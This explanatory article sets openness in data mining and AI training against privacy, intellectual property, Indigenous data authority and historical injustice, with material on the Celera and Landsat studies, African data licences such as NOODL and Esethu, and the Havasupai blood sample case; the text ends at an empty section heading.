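# Data mining and conflicting principles of AI ethics: openness against privacy, intellectual property and historical injustice

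## What data mining is and which principles it sets against each other

Data mining is the automated search of large bodies of data for patterns. The term covers a supermarket's analysis of its receipts and a hospital's search through patient files for the side effects of a drug. It also covers the training of AI models on text, images or sound, since training extracts regularities from many examples. Mining generally works better with more data, so scientists, companies and governments have a reason to want data to circulate freely. But patients may not want strangers to read their records, authors may not want their books copied, and some communities have reason to restrict access because they remember outsiders who studied their land, bodies or language and gave little back. Codes of AI ethics contain principles for many of these concerns, but they seldom specify which principle should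 prevail when two conflict.

### Mining, sharing and opening data

Suppose a shop keeps 1,000 receipts. Hamburger meat appears on 100 of them, or 10%. Onions and potatoes appear together on 50, and 30 of those 50 also include hamburger meat. Customers who buy onions and potatoes thus buy the meat 60% of the time, six times the overall rate. A program that counts every combination of products will find this rule even if nobody suspected it, and the shop can act on it, for instance by moving the meat. Rakesh Agrawal, Tomasz Imieliński and Arun Swami introduced this technique, association rule learning, in 1993 for sales records like these. The technique needs many records. With only 20 receipts, the shop would expect to see onions and potatoes together just once, which is too few to draw a rule from.

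Much data mining is secondary use, which means using data for a purpose other than the one they were collected for. The shop, for example, printed its receipts to record payments, so using them to study its customers is a secondary use.

The shop in the example also shared no data. Sharing data means passing them to somebody else, perhaps only to a single partner under contract, and opening them to everyone goes much further. *Enhancing Access to and Sharing of Data*, a policy brief from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, describes three levels of access. At the lowest level, the holder admits only authorised users and sets conditions, for example on the purpose of the work. At the middle level, anyone can have the data on the same terms, though perhaps for a fee. Open data, at the highest level, are machine-readable, free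 of charge, and available to anyone for any purpose, subject at most to requirements such as naming the source. The principle of openness favours moving data to higher levels.

Mining and openness can occur separately, since a company can mine records it keeps private and a government can publish tables that nobody mines. They are connected because data often become more informative when combined. The OECD's *Economic and social benefits of data access and sharing* (2019) describes how British researchers linked hospital records to cancer screening registries and used the result to improve how and when doctors diagnose cancer. Linking records also makes it easier to work out whom they describe, according to the same chapter.

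### Three meanings of transparency

Much confusion in this field comes from the word "transparency", which can refer to three different things. Openness means releasing the data so that others can check or reuse them. Disclosure means saying which data a developer used and how, and a company can do this with a list of sources while releasing none of the data. Explainability means that people can understand how a model works, which has little to do with who holds the data.

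Sanderson, Douglas and Lu (2023), in *Implementing Responsible AI*, use "transparency" mainly to mean disclosing details of the algorithm, the datasets, the training procedure and the system's measured performance. They use "explainability" to mean accounting for how a system gets from a given input to a given output, and note that developers sometimes treat the two words as synonyms. Even a complete explanation may not help much. The full mathematics of a neural network with millions of parameters is an explanation in the strict sense, but it is very hard for people to interpret.

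In *'Just What do You Think You're Doing, Dave?'*, Rogers, Baldwin and Leins (2021) propose a checklist for researchers who work with text. They point out that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires transparency towards the people whom the data describe. An organisation must tell them what it collects about them, for what purpose, and how long it will keep the data. This transparency limits secondary use, because a person who knows the stated purpose can object to a different one. So an argument for releasing data "in the interest of transparency" may conflict with the transparency that the Regulation protects.

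### Principles without a ranking

Hundreds of organisations have published principles for AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) reviewed 84 such documents from companies, research institutions and public bodies to find out whether a global agreement was emerging. They grouped the contents under eleven headings: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence (avoiding harm), responsibility, privacy, beneficence (doing good), freedom and autonomy, trust, sustainability, dignity, and solidarity. The documents converged on the first five but differed on what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to carry it out.

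A later review of 116 documents for the Council of Europe (2020) found no principle common to all of them, and sharp disagreement over practice despite general agreement. The reviewers also noted that few of the issuing organisations were in the global south, which may affect what the lists leave out. Neither intellectual property nor a people's authority over its own knowledge is among the eleven headings.

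Lists of AI ethics principles do not rank their contents because unranked lists are easier to agree on. Drafters with very different views can all sign "respect privacy" and "benefit society", since neither phrase settles how much of one to give up for the other. The Australian Government's eight AI principles include both, so a research director deciding whether to release patient records could use them to justify either decision.

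Ranking the principles by importance would not help much. If privacy ranked above social benefit, the smallest loss of privacy would outweigh any number of lives saved, and the reverse ranking has the same problem. Most people would accept publishing yearly cancer counts for a whole country but reject publishing named patients' files. Both cases involve the same two principles, so the different answers must depend on degree and circumstance, which a ranking leaves out.

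In *The Role and Limits of Principles in AI Ethics* (2019), Jess Whittlestone and colleagues argued that ethicists should turn their attention from principles to the tensions between them, because general principles hide disagreement, while describing a tension requires saying what one side stands to lose. Sanderson and colleagues took the same approach and catalogued ten interactions, not all of them conflicts, among accuracy, robustness, fairness, privacy, explainability and transparency. They worry that developers who meet a real conflict will haphazardly let one principle dominate, without assessing the risks and benefits on each side.

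A rule that Twitter imposed on researchers set users' control over their data against anonymity and reproducibility. Researchers who collected tweets could share only the identification numbers, and anyone who wanted the text had to download it again from the platform. Rogers and colleagues observe that this gave users the most control over their data, since a deleted tweet would be missing from later copies. It also ruled out anonymity, and other scientists could not repeat an experiment on the same data because some of the tweets were no longer available.

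Practitioners run into such conflicts in ordinary technical work. *AI Ethics Principles in Practice* (Sanderson, Douglas and colleagues, 2021) reports interviews with 21 scientists and engineers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, about the government's eight AI ethics principles. Privacy came up in 17 of the interviews. One participant described the trade-off between privacy and usefulness as a constant challenge, and another had deliberately chosen data that raised no privacy concerns. A third said of secondary use, "I consent for a particular application and that's it." Interviews with 21 people from one organisation cannot show how common these conflicts are.

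### What openness gains

Supporters of open data often tell success stories, but these don't show whether the same discoveries would have happened without open data. Two economists found better evidence in settings where something close to chance decided which data were restricted or missing.

Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, studied the race to sequence the human genome. The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990, and from 1996 its laboratories had to post new sequences on an open website within 24 hours. Celera, a private firm, began in 1999 and published a draft genome in 2001. Celera then controlled its data by contract for up to two years, until the public project had resequenced the same genes. Anyone could view the data, and academics could use them for non-commercial research, but nobody could redistribute them. Commercial users had to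 negotiate a licence, and drug companies reportedly paid between $5 million and $15 million a year for access. By 2003 all of Celera's genes were in the public domain, as the buyers had known they would be.

Williams could therefore compare 1,682 genes that had been under Celera's contract with 2,851 genes sequenced in the same year that had not. By 2009, the Celera genes had an average of 1.2 publications on their links to traits or diseases, compared with 2.1 for the other genes. Laboratories offered a diagnostic test for 3% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

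That comparison may exaggerate the harm, because the public project had gone early for genes of known medical value and Celera's genes may have been less promising. Williams ran two more tests to address this. The first followed each gene over time and found that publications rose once Celera's control ended and the gene became public. The second compared Celera's genes only with each other. The public project reached 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and earlier scientific interest in a gene did not predict which year it would be. Several years later, less had been established about the genes reached in 2003. Williams estimates that Celera's control reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30% overall.

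Celera never barred academics, so some of the loss may have come from doubt about the terms. One scientist told Williams she was unsure whether the contract allowed her to share the data with her own graduate students. Williams does not conclude that the world would have been better off without Celera, because its entry may have sped up the public project and some researchers may merely have moved to other genes. *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* (Sampat and Williams, 2019) found that gene patents had on average no important effect on later work. The results may differ because a patent application publishes the invention, whereas Celera's contract restricted the data themselves. If so, the Celera result is a better argument for open data than for weaker intellectual property in general.

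The second study, *The Private Impact of Public Maps* (Nagaraj, 2015), uses gaps in the coverage of Landsat, a US satellite programme that has photographed the Earth's land since 1972. Landsat's managers meant to cover all of it, but clouds and equipment failures, such as broken tape recorders, left some regions without a usable image for years. Satellite images can help gold exploration because they can reveal long faults in the Earth's crust, where minerals often occur. Nagaraj divided the land surface into 9,493 blocks, one for each image location, and matched them to 740 significant gold discoveries from 1950 to 1990. He then compared the change in discoveries in each block after mapping with the change over the same years in blocks that had not yet been mapped. Mapping nearly doubled the rate of discovery. Small exploration firms gained the most, as their share of discoveries rose from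 about 10% to 25%. The published version (Nagaraj, 2022) reports the same shares.

The images were not free at the time, although people sometimes cite this as evidence for free data. The US government sold them to buyers from any country, without intellectual property restrictions, at prices from about $10 for a small negative to $50 for a large colour photograph. That is the middle level on the OECD's scale. The images became free in 2008, and use has grown exponentially since then, according to *Current and near-term advances in Earth observation for ecological applications*. Easier access seems to have helped scientists much as it helped mining firms. Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan, in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, found that it increased the quantity and quality of research and brought in scientists with fewer resources.

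This is good evidence, but it comes from cases where the objections to openness are weakest, because a draft sequence of human genes and a photograph from 900 kilometres up are not files on patients or customers. Nagaraj also measures success by the discoveries of mining firms, so the rough estimate of $17 million in extra discoveries per mapped block over fifteen years does not include any gain or loss to the people who lived on the land.

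Estimates for whole economies are much less reliable. The OECD puts the benefits of access to public-sector data at 0.1% to 1.5% of gross domestic product (GDP), or 1% to 2.5% if private-sector data is included, though a few estimates reach 4%. The lowest figure comes from a 2006 British estimate of the total yearly value that public-sector data would have if public bodies stopped overcharging for it and restricting access to it. About half of that value already existed. One of the higher figures, 2.4% of the European Union's GDP in 2017, covers the entire "data economy", including data that companies sell to one another. Another study took a consultancy's estimate for seven sectors of the world economy and scaled it to the G20 countries. The OECD acknowledges that the studies differ in sectors covered, types of data, degree of openness and method. None of the estimates in its survey has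 a comparison group like Williams's or Nagaraj's, so it would be unwise to rely on any particular percentage.

The OECD roughly estimates that sharing data may create 10 to 20 times as much value for its users as for its holder, and 20 to 50 times as much for the wider economy, and that it sometimes leaves the holder worse off. If this is close to right, governments have good reason to promote openness even though holders have good grounds for resisting it.

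### Why people object

People who object to data mining on privacy grounds fear that others, such as employers or insurers, will learn facts about them and use those facts against them. Removing names gives limited protection, because someone with other information can often match a record to a person. Groups have a similar interest, called collective privacy. If a researcher publishes the rate of addiction in a named village, the figure reflects on everyone who lives there, even though no reader can identify any patient.

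Intellectual property rights let authors and some producers of data control copying, so they can charge for it or refuse it. They object that data miners take the value of their work without paying and may then sell a competing product. They also argue that people who cannot recover the cost of making something will make less of it. Some legislatures have nevertheless written exceptions for data mining into copyright law.

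Objections from cultural authority are about who has the right to decide, so neither anonymity nor payment answers them. In some communities, certain knowledge is reserved for certain people or occasions. A CSIRO participant interviewed by Sanderson and colleagues said that work with Indigenous data raises questions about whose country and whose knowledge are involved, and whether the data concern gendered or sacred spaces.

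Historical injustice means past wrongs, such as colonial rule, dispossession or racial exclusion, that still shape who holds data, who profits from them and who distrusts their use. A rule that treats everyone alike from now on leaves these inequalities in place. If data become free to all, the organisations with the most computers and trained staff may gain the most, which is part of what critics mean by "data colonialism". The Landsat evidence seems to contradict this, since small firms gained more than large ones. But even small exploration firms had geologists and investors, and in regions with poor legal and political institutions they gained nothing.

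### The FAIR and CARE principles

Scientists and Indigenous organisations have each written a standard for research data, starting from different concerns. A group of researchers and publishers issued the FAIR principles in 2016. Under these principles, data should be findable, with a permanent identifier and an entry in a searchable catalogue. They should also be accessible through a standard procedure, interoperable with other data through common formats and vocabularies, and reusable, with a clear licence and a record of where they came from. FAIR data need not be open, since access may require a login and an application form as long as the conditions are clear.

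The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, a network of Indigenous researchers and data specialists, published the CARE principles in 2019 for data about Indigenous peoples, their lands and their cultures. The letters stand for:

- collective benefit: the people concerned should gain from the use of the data;
- authority to control: they should govern how others collect and use them;
- responsibility: those who work with the data should be able to show how the work supports the people;
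- ethics: the rights and well-being of the people should be the main concern at every stage, including later reuse.

An inspector could check whether a dataset is FAIR without knowing anything about the people in it, but checking it against CARE requires knowing about the relationship between those people and the users of the data. A well-documented, downloadable archive of recorded ceremonies could be FAIR and still violate CARE if the community never agreed to its release. An archive can often satisfy both, for example by publishing a catalogue entry that anyone can find and letting the community decide who can access the recordings. This fails if the community does not want outsiders to know that the recordings exist.

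### Ways of settling a conflict

Suppose a health ministry is considering whether to publish its hospital records, without names, so that researchers can look for rare side effects of drugs.

The ministry could treat one principle as a fixed limit and refuse to publish without each patient's consent, whatever the researchers might find. Patients then know what to expect, and officials cannot sacrifice the interests of a few people for the convenience of many. But a tiny risk can block a large benefit, and the method fails when two such limits conflict. Still, a limit that a legislature sets after public debate is better than the haphazard choice that Sanderson and colleagues warn about.

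Cost-benefit balancing measures every consideration in the same unit. If publication would be worth £1 million to drug companies and would cost 100 patients £5,000 each in distress and lost insurance, the benefit is twice the cost and the ministry publishes. Each patient is still £5,000 worse off unless someone compensates them. The method also requires putting a monetary value on distress or the breach of a sacred rule, and the GDP estimates show how uncertain even the economic side can be. The OECD recommends that data be "as open as possible" and "as closed as necessary", which is sensible but provides no way to weigh openness against closure.

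Courts in Europe, Canada and elsewhere use a more structured method, the proportionality test, when a government restricts a right. It has four steps.

1. Is the aim legitimate? Finding dangerous side effects clearly is.
2. Is the measure suitable, meaning that it would actually help to achieve the aim? Publication would, if the records are good enough.
3. Is it necessary, or would a less intrusive measure work equally well? The ministry could instead admit approved researchers to a secure research platform, a controlled computer system on which they analyse the records without taking them away.
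4. Do the benefits justify the remaining harm to the people affected?

A measure that fails any step is rejected. In this example, publication probably fails the third step, so the court would not have to weigh lives against privacy. Avoiding that weighing is the test's main practical advantage over plain balancing. But it depends on the judges knowing what alternatives exist, and a platform that keeps out poorer researchers may not work as well as publication. If no less intrusive measure is available, the court must go on to the fourth step, which has all the difficulties of balancing.

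Another possibility is to let the people affected decide. For a single patient's file, that means asking the patient for consent. But a language or a set of inherited genes belongs to many people, so one person's consent exposes others, and a council or other collective body may have to decide. Somebody must then determine who speaks for the group and what happens to members who disagree. This approach also gives no say to sick people elsewhere who might have benefited from the research.

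Engineers can sometimes redesign the system to reduce the conflict. In federated learning, several computers train a model together while each keeps its own data. Differential privacy adds random noise so that the results reveal very little about any one person. Sanderson and colleagues report that the loss of accuracy is typically minor but can be considerably greater for minorities and other under-represented groups. A redesign may then replace a conflict between privacy and accuracy with one between privacy and fairness. Occasionally there is no trade-off. A CSIRO genomics researcher explained that splitting the data across machines protected privacy and was also faster. Whittlestone and colleagues observe that some tensions are more fundamental than others. Better technology may resolve a conflict that comes from the limits of current tools, but it can't resolve one that arises because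 a community does not want outsiders to ask the research question at all.

Real institutions usually mix these methods, and they often do not say which one they are using. Five questions make it possible to compare what they did:

- Who decided?
- By what rule?
- Who gained?
- Who bore the cost?
- Could the step be undone?

Reversibility is on the list because a holder can release closed data later but cannot recall copies of data already released. Deleting the original file does not remove what a model has learned from it.

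## Sharing African data with outside researchers and companies

Foreign foundations, universities and companies often pay for the data that researchers collect in Africa, and many also store and analyse it. Supporters of this sharing expect it to improve science and public policy. In *Narratives and Counternarratives on Data Sharing in Africa*, Abebe, Kingsley and colleagues (2021) weigh these expected benefits against privacy, intellectual property, cultural context, historical injustice and possible harm to marginalised communities. They argue that anyone judging whether data sharing is good must also specify whom it is good for.

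### Invented stories built on interviews

The researchers interviewed ten African data experts from universities, governments, startups and think tanks. Because speaking openly could have exposed the experts to retaliation, the researchers removed identifying details, quoted nobody, and wrote stories about fictional people in fictional countries. They based the stories only on problems that came up in at least three of the ten interviews, to exclude any one person's private grievance. Even with this rule, readers can't tell how common the problems are across the continent, or which details came from the interviews and which from the researchers' own experience.

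In one story, a European charity called DrinkUS West wants to improve access to clean water in a country called Buranda. It surveys members of the yetet'ebek'e community about their age, income, household, spending and water use, and records their names, addresses and phone numbers. Each person is paid the equivalent of $5 for the half-hour survey. Buranda's health ministry adds a decade of national data on health, education and poverty. The charity uses the combined data to estimate what people could pay for water and to predict which places have the most water-related disease. It publishes the predictions in a conference paper and passes survey data, including reported health problems, to government officials. Apart from a few early meetings, it never consults the community about who should see the data or predictions.

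Neither Buranda nor the charity exists, but Accel AI's *Is Data Mining Ethical?*, an article that draws on the paper, presents the story as a real case study.

Handing the survey answers to officials is an ordinary breach of individual privacy. The published predictions name nobody, but they harm people as members of a group. Suppose they put the risk of disease at 40% in one district and 5% elsewhere, and most people in that district belong to one ethnic minority. An employer who reads this may turn away everyone from the district, including the majority who are healthy. Removing names doesn't help, because the employer judges each person by the district's average risk. Differential privacy doesn't help much either, because it is designed to keep that average roughly accurate.

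To protect collective privacy, someone has to limit who sees the finding or how detailed the map is. Both limits have drawbacks. Engineers could use the same map to decide where to install clean water first, and a less detailed one might send them to the wrong village. The charity could have given the detailed version to the community and the engineers and published only national totals. The residents could have told the charity whether that would be acceptable.

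Another story is set in Wolonda, also an invented place. A researcher there wins a two-year grant from a foundation in the global north to help livestock farmers reach mainstream markets. His team collects genetic data on crops and animals, as well as the farms' business records. The farmers are sceptical, but over time they cooperate. Nobody writes down who else may have the data or what will happen to the data after the grant ends. The team then founds a company based on the dataset, and the records end up in a data centre at a university in the foundation's home country. The farmers stop trusting the researcher, who plans to expand into other parts of Wolonda.

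The company might well be useful, since disease forecasts could save animals. But the farmers gave their data to a research project, and the story includes no mention of a share for them in the business. If the original agreement had a sentence about commercial use, the farmers could have considered it while they could still refuse.

Distrust can also block harmless research. In a third story, farmers in "Nova Africa" won't give a doctoral student soil data because they fear the government will use the data to claim their land. An apartheid regime once took land from Black farmers there. The student wants to help farmers choose fertiliser, and she comes from another African country, so this isn't a conflict between north and south. But she plans to put her findings in public databases, and she can't promise how a future government will use them.

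### Health research and the Sanger dispute

Health research in Zambia, where outside funders supply up to 90% of the money, is a real case with some of the same problems. Walsh, Brugha and Byrne (2016) found imbalances of power at every stage, from choosing the questions to reporting the results. Abebe and colleagues write that the funders hold the bargaining power and Zambian scholars have little room to negotiate. But without the foreign money, much of the research might not take place.

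Abebe and colleagues also cite a systematic review by Mbaye and colleagues, which found that African scientists were under-represented as authors on biomedical papers published from 1980 to 2016 on research done in Africa. Critics call it "parachute research" when foreign scientists take data home and publish without the people who collected them. Fear of this helps explain why many African researchers support sharing with partners but are much less keen on open data. In one survey of South African researchers, only 19.4% said they currently shared their data.

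Nagaraj and colleagues, however, found that easier access to satellite images brought in scientists with fewer resources. But those scientists had not paid for the satellite. If a laboratory in Lusaka spends three years collecting blood samples and then publishes the data, a better-equipped laboratory in Boston may analyse the data first. Abebe and colleagues suggest giving African researchers enough time to use their data before wider release. That seems fair, though Williams's results on Celera's genes suggest that even a temporary restriction can reduce research for years after it ends.

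In 2019, the journalist Linda Nordling reported in *Science* that whistleblowers had accused the Wellcome Sanger Institute, a British genetics laboratory, of planning to commercialise a gene chip without the donors' consent or proper agreements with its African partners. A gene chip tests a DNA sample at many preselected positions, and this one drew on DNA from hundreds of Africans. Stellenbosch University in South Africa demanded that the institute return its samples. The institute denied misusing them and said it had not profited from the chip.

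Whether the plan was permissible depends on the donors' consent forms and the universities' contracts, regardless of how much the chip earned. A donor may agree to research but not to a product, and a university may send samples abroad under a contract that allows only research. But such a chip has scientific value, because chips designed around European DNA miss many variants that are common in Africa. Refusing all commercial use could leave African patients with worse tests.

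### The data colonialism argument

Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias (2019), in *Data Colonialism*, argue that the large-scale collection of personal data is literally a new form of colonialism. Colonial powers treated land, minerals and labour as free for the taking and invented legal grounds for doing so. In their view, technology companies treat everyday life as the same kind of free raw material, and use terms of service that few people read as their legal grounds. Colonial wealth helped to build industrial capitalism, and Couldry and Mejias expect the appropriation of data to prepare another stage of capitalism. They acknowledge that data companies don't use the violence of the conquistadors, but they argue that both dispossess people.

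Abebe and colleagues apply the idea more narrowly. They point out that Western companies such as Amazon, Google and Facebook control a significant part of Africa's digital infrastructure. They also say that slogans such as "connecting the unconnected" resemble the old civilising mission.

Critics find the analogy between data collection and colonialism loose. Violence and racial rule were central to colonialism, so a theory that sets them aside omits most of what made it monstrous. Recording data also doesn't dispossess people the way seizing land does, since a farmer can no longer farm seized land, but people whose speech a company records can still speak their language and record it again. And if Facebook users in Ohio are also victims of data colonialism, as Couldry and Mejias believe, the concept can't explain what is special about Zambia.

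These objections are strong against the literal version of the theory but weaker against the specific complaints, because people can lose something even if they still have the data. A community may lose the chance to sell first, or control over knowledge that it kept private. Past colonial rule also partly explains why the laboratories, funders and computers are where they are. Someone can accept these points without deciding whether "colonialism" is the right word, and can check them by looking at who pays for research, whose names are on the papers and who sells the products.

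### What withholding costs

Africans often lose out when data stay closed, too. Alabi, Hedderich and colleagues (2025), in *Charting the Landscape of African NLP*, note that Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all major language models of 2024, did not list any African language as officially supported. *Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for African Low-Resource Languages* (2025), a review of speech datasets, found recordings in 111 of Africa's more than 1,500 languages. Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, had more than 22,000 hours of unlabelled recordings from YouTube, while South Africa's isiXhosa, with about 8 million native speakers, had about 61 hours of public recordings.

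Alicia Martin and colleagues (2019) found that scores for predicting disease from DNA were several times more accurate for people of European ancestry than for others. Researchers had developed the scores mostly on European DNA. The scores rely on markers that tend to occur near the variants that cause disease, and a marker that works in one population may not work in another. More African data would help correct this disparity.

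Copyright can keep data from Africans too. Melissa Omino, who heads CIPIT, a research centre for intellectual property and technology law at Strathmore University in Nairobi, gave an example in a talk in February 2025 (*The NOODL license*). Masakhane, a network of African researchers who build language technology, had been using JW300, a collection of text from the Jehovah's Witnesses' website, which has translations in many African languages. Omino said the site's copyright notice excluded text and data mining. African researchers therefore needed an American organisation's permission to analyse text in their own languages, and Masakhane abandoned the collection on CIPIT's advice.

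Masakhane's members then set out to record speakers themselves, which is expensive. Many funders require grantees to release the results under CC0, a legal tool from the non-profit Creative Commons with which creators give up all rights in a work. Omino fears that foreign companies will then build products faster and sell them to African governments, while African developers remain data collectors. According to *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025), researchers could not release a collection of more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a dialect spoken in Namibia, because no licence would have benefited the people who created the collection.

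### The Nwulite Obodo licence

Omino and Chijioke Okorie, a law professor at the University of Pretoria, wrote the Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL) to fill this gap. It came out in September 2024, and its Igbo name refers to building up a community. Okorie and Omino (2025) argue in *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* that ordinary open licences are unfair because they give a multinational and a Nairobi startup the same terms, although only the multinational has the computers to use the data quickly. Their work had funding from the Mozilla Foundation and Meta.

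They support the argument with a story about African researchers who build a corpus in 20 languages. A funder releases it under CC0, and a technology giant uses it to build a translation tool that local schools can't afford. Like Buranda, the story is a composite, this one drawn from conversations with people in the field. The events are plausible, but the story is not evidence that they have happened.

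CIPIT's *The Nwulite Obodo Open Data License* summarises the terms:

- **Permission.** Users in developing countries may use, modify and share the dataset there without paying. They can't sublicense it. Anyone who receives a copy from them gets the same rights under the same terms.
- **Attribution.** Users must keep the creators' names and copyright notices.
- **Sharing.** Users in developing countries who share a modified version must put it under the same licence or a compatible one. They must verify where the recipient is before sending it outside the developing world.
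- **Benefits.** Users elsewhere must pay the provider, or give it some other benefit, before they use the data.
- **Other rights.** The licence excludes patents and trademarks. It doesn't license moral, publicity or privacy rights, but providers promise not to assert them against permitted uses.
- **Quality.** Providers offer the data as they are, without a guarantee of accuracy.
- **Ending.** A user who breaks the terms loses all rights automatically and can regain them by correcting the violation within 30 days. The licence also ends for a country that no longer counts as developing, after a grace period of five years.

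The benefit need not be money; Okorie and Omino mention access to computers and joint projects in which the people who made the dataset help build the product. An accompanying form, the African Dataset Creation Split Sheet, lets contributors record who did what and agree on percentages at the start. Without such an agreement, a community that received a payment might have no agreed way to divide it.

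The licence counts any country that the World Bank does not classify as high-income as a developing country. Tarkowski (2026), in *noodl An experiment in equitable data licensing*, a report commissioned by the Mozilla Foundation, points out that this gives Chinese companies the easy terms, although China has some of the world's largest AI developers. A small university in Portugal would have to offer a benefit. Country is a poor measure of a user's resources. A threshold based on revenue or computing power would be a better measure, though harder to check.

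Descriptions of the licence also differ on commercial use. According to Okorie and Omino, users in developing countries may use the data commercially only outside those countries, so they "cannot sell products or outputs" to their own community. CIPIT's summary includes the same restriction. Tarkowski finds no general restriction on commercial use in the legal text, only the duty of richer users to provide a benefit. If Okorie and Omino are right, the licence would block the local business it is supposed to encourage. For example, a Kenyan startup could not sell a Dholuo voice service to a Kenyan clinic.

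Okorie and Omino base the principle of treating users differently on *Blind SA v Minister of Trade, Industry and Competition*, a 2022 ruling of South Africa's Constitutional Court. The court held that copyright law could not require permission as if blind and sighted readers were in the same position. Okorie and Omino reason that a data licence should likewise take account of who is using it. But the ruling removed an obstacle for disadvantaged readers, whereas NOODL adds one for advantaged companies. That helps African developers only if the companies pay, or if the obstacle delays them long enough for local firms to compete. If the companies leave an African language out of their products instead, its speakers are worse off.

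Enforcement is the licence's weakest point, as Okorie and Omino acknowledge. Once a dataset is public, its owners may be unable to trace who has used it, let alone take them to court. A speech model, for example, doesn't come with a list of the people whose voices it was trained on. Okorie and Omino propose that governments set a standard for how AI developers use other people's data.

### Esethu and African Next Voices

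Lelapa AI, a South African research company, wanted a narrower licence that distinguishes Africa from everywhere else, partly because developing countries also differ in power. It took ideas from NOODL and from a Māori licence for language data. Under its Esethu licence, anyone may use a dataset for research and other non-commercial purposes. Commercial users need a separate agreement and must pay a fee, which Lelapa waives for African companies. Rajab and colleagues count a company as African if it is registered and has its headquarters in an African country, or if its largest shareholding is African. All income must fund more recordings of isiXhosa or, if the partners agree, of other African languages.

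The first Esethu dataset contains ten hours of isiXhosa speech. Eight speakers, four men and four women, read from a South African government magazine, mostly on laptops, and were paid what Rajab and colleagues call a fair rate. After training on the recordings, a speech recogniser's word error rate, which measures mistakes against the number of words spoken, fell from 35.6% to 31.0%. The test used only 40 minutes of speech from two people, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

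The financial plan is much less convincing. Rajab and colleagues project that reinvested fees could expand the dataset from 10 to 893 hours within a year. They assume that monthly income starts at 1% of the dataset's original cost and grows by 20% each quarter. Over twelve months that adds up to about 16% of the original cost, enough for fewer than two extra hours at the original price. Reaching 893 hours would require far cheaper recording or far more customers. Rajab and colleagues report no actual income from licences.

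African Next Voices relies on grants. Maseno University in Kenya, the University of Pretoria and Data Science Nigeria lead the project, with support from the Gates Foundation. According to *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), a paper from Meta about speech recognition in more than 1,600 languages, the project aims to collect tens of thousands of hours of speech in up to twenty widely spoken African languages. The BBC reported in September 2025 that the teams had recorded about 9,000 hours in 18 languages and would make the data openly accessible.

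Meta also gave the project funding and other resources. This is also a form of benefit-sharing, but the company contributes before the recording starts and nobody has to trace what it does later. Developers everywhere get the data. Speakers and local institutions get paid work but give up a claim on later profits. For a language with little commercial value, money in advance may be the better deal.

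### Uptake in 2025 and 2026

Maseno University's Centre for Applied Artificial Intelligence was the first to use NOODL, according to CIPIT's *About NOODL*. Speakers of Dholuo, a language of western Kenya, attended workshops on the available licences and chose NOODL. The resulting dataset, Mozilla Data Collective's *DhoNam* (2025), has 51 hours of speech from 59 people. Mozilla Data Collective is an online platform that opened in November 2025 and lets communities set terms for their data or sell the data.

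The Dholuo listing is milder than the NOODL licence, which makes a benefit a condition of use. The listing "encouraged" users in developed countries to form partnerships that help the community, for example through scholarships, translation tools or local jobs, but it sets no price or minimum contribution. Its privacy terms are much firmer and prohibit users from trying to identify the speakers or clone their voices.

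In April 2026, Tarkowski described NOODL as a licence with a single dataset, but Mozilla Data Collective lists several others. *Teke-Laali-TTS-Dataset* (2025) contains seven hours of speech in a Bantu language from the Congo, and *Lingala-TTS-Dataset* (2026) contains about four and a half hours of Lingala. Other datasets contain nearly five hours of Mbosi from a single speaker and 2,154 lines of literary text in Mada and French. *DataTrust Africa* (2026) offers over 350 radio clips from northern Uganda, so far all in English. The four speech datasets in African languages total less than 70 hours, under 1% of what African Next Voices had recorded by September 2025. Tarkowski gives no example of a company that has paid or provided a benefit under the licence.

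Funders are one reason for the slow start. Creative Commons' *CC Licenses, Data Governance, and the African Context* (2026) acknowledges that funders often require CC0 or CC BY (whose only condition is attribution), which leaves grantees little room to use licences like NOODL. Okorie and Omino want funders to let grantees choose the licence.

Maseno's dataset also faces competition from open data. Google worked with African institutions on WAXAL, a speech collection in many African languages. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* explains that the partners keep ownership of the data they collected, but the whole collection is available under an open licence. WAXAL includes Dholuo, so a company can use its recordings to train a model on the language without owing anything to the speakers in Maseno's dataset.

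## The Havasupai blood samples: research beyond what donors agreed to

The Wolonda farmers, who gave data to a research project and later saw a company form around the data, are fictional. Something similar happened to the Havasupai, a people of about 650 who mostly live in Supai, a village at the bottom of the Grand Canyon in Arizona. In the early 1990s more than 200 of them gave blood for what they understood to be a diabetes study. Scientists at Arizona State University (ASU) and elsewhere later used the blood to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migration, and the tribe found out only in 2003. Nobody seems to have made money from a product, so the dispute was mainly about secondary use and who may permit it.

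### The diabetes study and the consent form

*Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents* (Drabiak-Syed, 2010) reports that diabetes affected 45% of the tribe's men and 50% of its women. In 1989 a member of the tribe asked for help from John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University (ASU) who had worked in Supai since 1963. Martin recruited Therese Markow, an ASU geneticist. Markow also wanted to study schizophrenia, according to the Arizona Court of Appeals in *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008). Martin told her that the Havasupai probably wouldn't be interested, but he didn't rule it out.

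In March 1990 the researchers presented a "diabetes" project to the Tribal Council, which approved it unanimously. Less than two months later Markow won a grant of $92,880 to study schizophrenia in the Havasupai. Phoenix New Times' *Indian Givers* reported in 2004 that nobody told the council about the grant. The blood collection began in the summer of 1990.

More than 100 people signed a consent form headed "Medical Genetics at Havasupai". The stated purpose was "to study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". Markow had also prepared a script for the researchers to read aloud, which listed diabetes, schizophrenia and depression as examples of complicated diseases. Kevin Zuerlein, the young doctor who collected the blood, later said that he hadn't read the script word for word but had explained that the project was about diabetes. Sterling (2011) reports in *Genetic Research among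 the Havasupai* that most donors had not finished high school and many spoke English as a second language.

In 1991 a graduate student, Daniel Benyshek, took over. He noticed that people were reluctant to sign papers, so he asked only for oral consent and told each donor that the research was about diabetes. Markow says that he did collect signed forms and that they went missing when she changed universities. If Benyshek is right, some donors signed a broad form after a talk about diabetes, and the rest signed nothing and heard only about diabetes.

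### The later studies and their discovery

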